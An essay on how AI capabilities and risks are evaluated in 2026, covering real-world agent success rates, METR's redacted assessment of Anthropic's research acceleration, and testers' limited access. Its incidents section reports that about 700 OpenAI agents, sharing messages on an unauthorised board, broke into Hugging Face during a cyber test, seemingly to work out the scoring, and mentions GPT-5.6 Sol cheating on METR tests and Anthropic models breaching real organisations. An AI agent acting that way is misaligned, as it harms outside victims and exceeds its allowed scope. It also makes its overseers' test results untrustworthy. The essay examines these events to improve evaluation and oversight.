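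AI research is the threat model with the most outcome data. Researchers at AI companies give real work to AI agents every day, and a failed task usually wastes little more than time. In September and November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its agents succeed, so people can now compare benchmark results with real work.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks that agents can complete in real use. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The time horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. He also argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied.

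Google's figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so nobody can use it to measure growth. The rise in OpenAI's success rates from March to October, from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones, allows a rough check of Naam's claims. If a typical task takes a person about 2.8 hours in the first group and 5.7 hours in the second, METR's logistic curve gives these horizons:

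| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure at 80% agrees with Naam's, though partly by luck. He raised his estimate to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, while this calculation does not. The 80% row is also less reliable because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to 15-minute tasks.

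If these figures are roughly right, Naam is correct that the horizon grew slowly at 80% success, but at 50% it grew almost as fast as METR's benchmarks suggest. The two rates differ because the curve of success against task length became flatter. In March, each doubling in task length halved the odds of success, but by October it reduced them by only 37%. Agents had improved most on long tasks, which moved the 50% point a long way and the 80% point very little.

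In real work, 80% success may also be hard to reach for reasons unrelated to a model's skill. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible because they are too vague or depend on a broken tool. An agent then has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Benchmark makers try to remove such tasks, so benchmark scores are mostly unaffected.

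### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Some of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist who knows the field might be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would shrink the gaps of 33 and 41 times to 3.3 and 4.1 times, which is six or seven months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

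Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolated from an index of general ability. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

Human help complicates the comparison further. The models in METR's tests work alone, but in OpenAI's September data, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work would fail a test of full autonomy, but it might still save a researcher most of the day. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and it excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. The excluded cases may well include much of the vaguely defined work that agents do worst.

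OpenAI warns that its staff may have started delegating different work between March and October as the models improved, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rise in success overstates the agents' progress if staff learned to choose tasks that suit the agents, and understates it if they began handing over harder tasks of the same length.

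A similar problem spoiled METR's experiment on how much AI speeds up open-source programmers' work. Among newly recruited programmers, the estimated speedup was only 4%, with an interval that included zero. But METR (2026) warned that the speedup could be much larger for the programmers and tasks that selection had kept out of the experiment. METR began redesigning the study and noted that wider use of AI had made such effects harder to measure.

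A fair comparison would use the same tasks, the same models and the same success rate. OpenAI could save several hundred tasks that its researchers delegated to agents in one month, along with the files the agents needed. It could then run old and new models on those tasks without human help and ask the researchers who set them whether they would accept the results. Comparing the results with the same models' scores on METR's tasks would show how much of their benchmark performance carries over to real work. Because the tasks would stay the same, changes in what people delegate could not explain an improvement. The runs might take days, though judging the results would take a lot of researchers' time.

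Even then, one average would hide large differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. The Russian report gives 29% for building environments for training and evaluating models. Building these environments is the delegated work closest to making new tests, so evaluators may get less help from AI than OpenAI's headline figures suggest.

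Real office work is also the wrong comparison for some threats. An attacker can choose a well-defined target, see whether the attack worked and try again, much as a model can in a benchmark. Benchmark results may therefore be a better guide to cyberattacks than success rates on researchers' requests, though those requests are closer to what evaluators want to predict about the automation of AI research.

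### Working code and rejected research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 open questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

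A program that only checked whether the code worked might have counted both attempts as successes. The authors knew the questions well enough to judge whether the work answered them, and automatic scoring leaves out that kind of judgement.

Two cases can't establish a failure rate. Even if agents produced acceptable research 78% of the time, there would be a 5% chance of two rejections in a row. The authors might also have rejected a first attempt by a capable newcomer, or been too attached to their own approach. More cases would help, especially if authors judged work by people and by agents without knowing which was which.

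OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found, because OpenAI's claim concerns tasks that people have already defined, and a system that can do such a task may not do it reliably.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

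From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as a whole. Success rates on individual tasks don't measure this. If agents write code ten times as fast but researchers still wait weeks for experiments to finish, overall progress may hardly change.

Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers worked on the project. According to METR's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of computing and training efficiency, headcount, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

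METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

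The statistical interval does not cover all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. For example, suppose scores seemed to rise by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, but the true earlier rate was 13. Progress would then have sped up by a factor of about 1.5, not 1.9. The other explanation METR considered is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

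METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, that would put Anthropic at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to greater spending and other inputs.

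In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated a much larger effect, saying the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up does not translate directly into faster progress for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

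The change appears smaller at OpenAI. On its internal version of Epoch AI's index, its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the field since late 2024. This result is only loosely comparable with METR's, because OpenAI compared its models with the whole field, while METR compared Anthropic's models with their own past. Still, it is a reason not to assume that METR's finding about Anthropic applies to every developer.

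### A finding that readers cannot check

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

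Outsiders can recalculate METR's time horizons, but they can't check its main conclusions about Anthropic that way. Readers have to treat those conclusions more like an auditor's opinion and ask how much METR saw, how competent it is and what might bias it.

METR does fairly well by these standards. It saw far more than outsiders usually do, and it could disclose whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking for one. However, Mother Jones reports that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and METR acknowledges that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also depends on Anthropic's permission for further access.

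METR was still willing to contradict Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had claimed that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

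METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers could not have learned this from the public report, so confidential access can reveal errors even when the public can't check the results.

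Outsiders should be able to check part of METR's finding later. Mowshowitz notes that the steady acceleration is clear only on charts that include unreleased Anthropic models. When Anthropic releases them, anyone with access can benchmark them and see whether the scores fit METR's estimate. This would test the rate of progress but wouldn't show how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

To test that explanation, Anthropic could give the same evidence to a second team that had not seen METR's conclusions. This looks feasible, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators it works with. But two teams that rely on the same internal measure could both be misled by its faults, such as its focus on tasks that are easy to verify. Anthropic could also agree to publish the removed passages after a year or two, when they would be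 less useful to competitors. Mowshowitz favours a quicker route, in which Congress would demand the full report.

### When the tests caused the incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of dangerous cyber capabilities. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and temporarily shut down the service it used to run training environments.

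An independent METR investigation published on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI had believed the agents were isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI identified the likely culprits nine days after the attack began, and the public had an independent account within seven weeks. This is much faster than a laboratory trial. Hugging Face's role also matters, because a victim that detects an attack can disclose it without waiting for the developer.

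Disclosure can take longer when the developer has to find the problem itself. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

### Whether earlier tests had given warning

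Evaluators had seen some elements of the Hugging Face attack before July. Cyber tests had shown that models could exploit software flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's June tests had shown, on a smaller scale, the score-seeking that METR later found in the attack.

Evaluators had mostly not tested how large numbers of agents would behave together. A test of one agent could not have revealed that hundreds would share information and join an attack. The warnings were specific enough to justify better isolation, but nobody seems to have published a forecast of an attack like this one.

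Even as a single event, the incident is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents could break into a real company under those conditions. It also disproved the assumption that the agents were isolated, which no benchmark score had measured.

One attack can't establish how often such attacks would happen. Estimating that also requires the number of comparable runs in which the agents stayed within bounds, because one failure in 100 runs is very different from one in a million. The attack is statistically closer to a single observation than to 700 independent ones, since the 700 agents exchanged messages and had the same task.

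The agents were also working on a hacking test, so the same models may behave differently for an ordinary customer. Conditions would also differ if a criminal directed them at a target. The attack shows that the models have an ability criminals might exploit, but it doesn't measure how much they would help a criminal, because nobody attempted the same attack without them.

Known incidents also don't show how many others went unnoticed. Developers can estimate the total from the overlap between two monitoring methods, if the methods work independently. Suppose one method finds 20 incidents, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first method caught 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds. If it also caught two thirds of all incidents, the total is about 30, and both methods missed about five. The true number of missed incidents is probably higher, because the second method is more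 likely to miss an incident that the first one missed.

Evaluators could learn more from each incident by forecasting it in retrospect, as the first computer weather forecasters did with past weather. They could give the test results available on 10 July to people who knew nothing about the attack, mix in descriptions of similar but harmless runs, and ask how likely each run was to end in a real intrusion. If one method gave the Hugging Face run a 5% chance and another gave it 0.1%, the attack would count as 50 to 1 evidence for the first. A method that predicted disaster for every run would lose that advantage on the harmless ones. Developers would have to supply the records of the harmless runs, which they have less reason to publish than the incidents.

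## What reviews, expert panels and evaluators report about current practice

METR and AISI publish a lot about their methods, but they are probably more careful than most people who write tests for AI models. Systematic reviews give a better picture of ordinary practice because reviewers choose their sample by fixed rules and judge every test by the same criteria.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, picked out those that mentioned such benchmarks, and had an AI model discard the ones that did not fit. A team of 29 experts then reviewed the remaining 522 articles and kept 445. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what its makers meant to measure, how they chose and scored the tasks, and how they supported their claims.

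| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

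The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes benchmarks whose authors only suggested that their design came closer to what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Reuse can limit what a score measures. For example, problems in the AIME, a mathematics competition, use numbers that are easy to work with because contestants can't use calculators. A model's score on those problems would not predict how well it does with larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

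Two of the experts independently reviewed each of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This corresponds to giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question about 76% of the time. Small differences between the percentages in the table therefore mean little, but 16% is low even allowing for this disagreement.

The articles date from 2024 or earlier, so most were written before Miller's advice on error bars appeared. The sample covers language-model benchmarks in general, and tests of dangerous capabilities may be better or worse. Still, the missing error bars would be much quicker to add than the missing human baselines.

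Researchers can also check some benchmarks long after their release. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent validity (scores correlate with scores on tests of the same ability) and discriminant validity (scores do not correlate with scores on tests of other abilities). Anyone with enough published scores can calculate these correlations without running a model, but they would not show whether any of the benchmarks predicts harm.

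### What developers leave out of their reports

Developers describe their safety tests in model reports, also called system cards, which they usually publish when they release a model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its criteria include how many questions a test has, how the evaluators elicited the model's best performance, how well people do on the test, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The standard measures how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are, so a clear description of a bad test could get full marks.

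Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed available. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave some or all of the information for at least one test. No report met nearly that many criteria for any single test. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

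None of the three companies gave a sample question, fully described how it elicited capabilities, or said concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Outsiders would most need these details to judge whether a reassuring result is due to a weak model or a weak test.

Omissions like these can hide a real change in ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI had the models pick a single answer to each question, but SecureBio, which made the test, recommends the harder task of finding every correct answer. When SecureBio ran it that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed its choice of format but not how it might affect the scores. However, SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.

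Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added the human scores and found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The human scores were already public, so adding them required no new research.

Developers have reasons to leave some details out of their reports. A sample question about weapons could be dangerous, and elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company give such details to an independent body, which would vouch for them in the report. This works only if the company is honest with that body. Their cautionary examples include the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

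Three reports from early 2025 can't show how developers report their tests now. The companies wrote them before the standard existed, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. All three authors had also helped write the standard, although they sent their grades to the companies and considered any objections. Other people could grade newer reports against the standard in a few weeks, which would show whether a published checklist changes what developers do.

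### Grades for the companies' policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, graded what twelve companies promise in their safety policies (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best policy on every criterion would have scored 54%.

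That imaginary company would have scored 75% on risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be developed. If so, companies can improve how they manage risk faster than how they measure it. However, the two scores are based on different checklists, and the one for risk analysis may simply be more demanding.

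The companies' promises about testing varied widely. Anthropic got full marks for saying how often it would test its models, because it tied the schedule to both calendar time and the amount of computing used in training. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it would elicit a model's abilities, while five companies scored zero. Eight companies scored 10% or less on setting numerical thresholds for danger.

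None of the twelve companies had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression, and all scored zero on this measure.

These are grades for documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model report even though its policy committed it to sharing test results. Grades also depend heavily on what the graders count. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, which came third in its grading, and it assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

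Using a different method, an expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight companies on a broader range of practices and reached a similarly gloomy conclusion. The index described an industry "struggling to keep pace with its own rapid capability advances".

### From "nascent" to "not fully mature"

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included staff from AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) says that the science of evaluating what frontier AI systems can do and tend to do "remains nascent", and that existing ways of measuring risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

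When the group met again in May 2026, it changed its description of the field from "remains nascent" to "not fully mature". The change may not reflect progress, because both phrases could describe the same field, nobody had defined either one, and the membership had changed. When a hundred people comment on a draft, the final wording may also reflect what everyone can accept more than what most of them think. In both years the group agreed that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability, a claim that is more specific and matters most for safety.

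A survey could measure such a change properly if it asked evaluators the same precise questions every year. It might ask each team how likely it is that, within twelve months, somebody will get a substantially better result from the model the team has just tested. A year later, the organisers could compare the answers with what happened. If better results had appeared in 40% of the cases where teams said 10%, people would know how far to discount the teams' confidence.

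Nobody seems to have published a survey of evaluators about their working conditions. The questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes six questions about outside testing before release, but it went to the companies, not the testers. Evaluators' views of their working conditions are therefore known mainly from interviews, and evaluators with complaints may be more willing to give them.

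### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many share one connection to the model with other testing groups, and the developer caps their usage. The testers also complained that computing costs were rising as tests grew longer.

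Charnock and colleagues found the same shortage of time in developers' own reports. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week with each model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

A shorter testing window allows fewer attempts. In one round of elicitation, evaluators run a test, read the transcripts and fix whatever went wrong. Suppose two teams use equally fast software, and each round takes two working days and has a 30% chance of revealing an ability they had missed. A team with four working days gets two rounds and has a 51% chance of finding the ability. A team with 20 gets ten rounds and has a 97% chance.

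Usage caps undo the advantage of running tests in parallel. Suppose a test consists of 500 long tasks that each use two million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If usage is capped at a million tokens a minute, the test takes about 17 hours. If four groups share that cap equally, each group's test takes almost three days, which may be most of the time the evaluators have.

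Longer windows have drawbacks too, because they take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so that the version people use is not the one outsiders tested.

Evaluators also differ in what they are able to do with a model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | When it might be enough |
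|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the output | Minimal information | A small update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | See some of its internal workings and train it on their own data | Substantial information | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | See all of its internal activity and train it by methods of their own | Comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

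With more access to a model, evaluators can avoid a great deal of repeated testing. At AL2, for example, they can see the probability the model gives to each possible next token. On a simple multiple-choice question, they can therefore see how likely the model is to pick the right answer, instead of estimating it by asking many times. In Miller's example, this would cut the variance of the score by two thirds in a single pass, which is the most that repeated attempts could achieve. The method doesn't work for an agent's long tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens.

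AL2 also permits fine-tuning, which recovered hidden programming ability in *The Elicitation Game* when better prompts had failed. Evaluators at AL1 cannot use fine-tuning, the method most likely to show that their results are wrong.

Developers worry that outsiders with deeper access will leak their secrets. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can largely address this with measures other industries already use, such as supervised reading rooms and temporary accounts. These measures take staff time to set up, and the people with the right experience may be busy.

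Some developers give evaluators more than the minimum access. Before one model's release, SecureBio tested versions of it with the biological content filter switched off. The model scored higher than all the human experts on questions about biology, but even with this access, the results on longer tasks were less conclusive.

### What new tests cost

Evaluators also face costs unrelated to access, such as buying the material for harder tests. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models for others. He told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

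A set of 20, the number of browser flaws OpenAI used to test Astra, would cost between $1 million and $2 million at those prices. The set might not stay useful for long, because once evaluators report the flaws so that the software's makers can fix them, the flaws soon become public and may end up in training data. Keeping them secret would leave everyone who uses the software exposed. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by searching the open internet, which would be cheaper but would mean letting a model with hacking skills act on real systems.

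### When testing has to stop

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had halted external cyber evaluations for a time after its models breached real organisations during tests. It later tightened its test environments. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for similar reasons. Both decisions look right, but evaluators learn nothing about the most dangerous abilities while the tests are paused, and the models may continue to improve. If the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by almost half during a two-month pause.

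Tighter security can also slow the work after testing resumes. Somebody may have to approve each tool the model uses, or inspect each run before the next one starts, so testing can go no faster than that person can check. Cutting the model off from the internet makes a test safer but less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. Evaluators then have to build a convincing imitation of the internet or accept that they may underestimate the model.

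Much of this is needed only once, because a secure environment can be reused for many tests as long as it remains secure. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, doubts that people can build reliable containment for a system much smarter than they are, though he agrees that tighter isolation, closer monitoring and earlier testing would all help.

Earlier testing has become more popular since the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model could cause damage during training or internal tests. Testing during training would also give evaluators more than a few days. But they would be testing an unfinished model and would have to retest it whenever it changed significantly.

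### How much the field has settled

Evaluators seem to be starting to share methods. Miller's statistical methods and free software for applying them are publicly available. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template with their reporting standard. SecureBio now publishes all its model scores on one public dashboard, which covers nine companies over more than three years. Readers can use it to check whether a new model is better at biology than older ones on the same tests, without piecing together scores from reports that used different versions.

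Companies that sign the European code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to their three access levels. On that reading, a developer could call AL1 appropriate and let evaluators only send prompts. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, asks for "sufficient technical access", which is similarly open to interpretation.

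California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own policy. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The rule may also discourage precise commitments, since a company that promises to "consider" a pause is harder to fine than one that promises to pause at a stated score.

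Lawmakers have begun to decide what developers must disclose and roughly how much time testers should get, without waiting for the field to become "ready for law", as Apollo Research put it. People can agree on these questions quickly because answering them requires no new measurements. Neither the rules nor the voluntary standards specify the score at which a model counts as dangerous.

### Money, law or dependence

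One view is that money and legislation could remove most of these limits. Funders could pay for computing and new tests, and a law could guarantee evaluators 20 working days and their own connection. Charnock and colleagues lean toward this view because they think technical means and ordinary business safeguards can make deeper access safe.

Chan thinks the underlying problem is the relationship between evaluators and developers. Companies choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He told Axios that short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all feel "downstream of this problem".

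Evaluators' dependence on developers explains some of these limits better than others. Developers decide how long outside evaluators can test a model and how much they can use it, and an evaluator who complains too loudly may get no access next time. But developers don't set the price of unpublished software flaws, and AISI had to stop its riskiest tests even though it is a government body.

Depending on a company for access doesn't always stop an evaluator from criticizing it. METR needed Anthropic's permission for access and still concluded that the company had publicly understated how much AI was speeding up its research. But the public sees only the criticisms that evaluators choose to make, so one critical report is weak evidence of how often others hold back. Anthropic's right to remove passages from METR's later report is clearer evidence of dependence, because it limited what readers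 could check even though METR was willing to speak.

The two views also overlap, because a legal right to test a model would make evaluators less dependent on goodwill. That right would have to be specific, because a reluctant developer could otherwise grant all 20 days over a connection too slow to finish one test, or give full access to a model that still refuses every dangerous request. Evaluators could help show how much difference formal rules such as Europe's code make by publishing, for every model they test, how many days they had, what usage cap applied and which safeguards were switched off. If testing periods stay as short for companies that signed the code as for those that did not, the code's 20 days have changed little.
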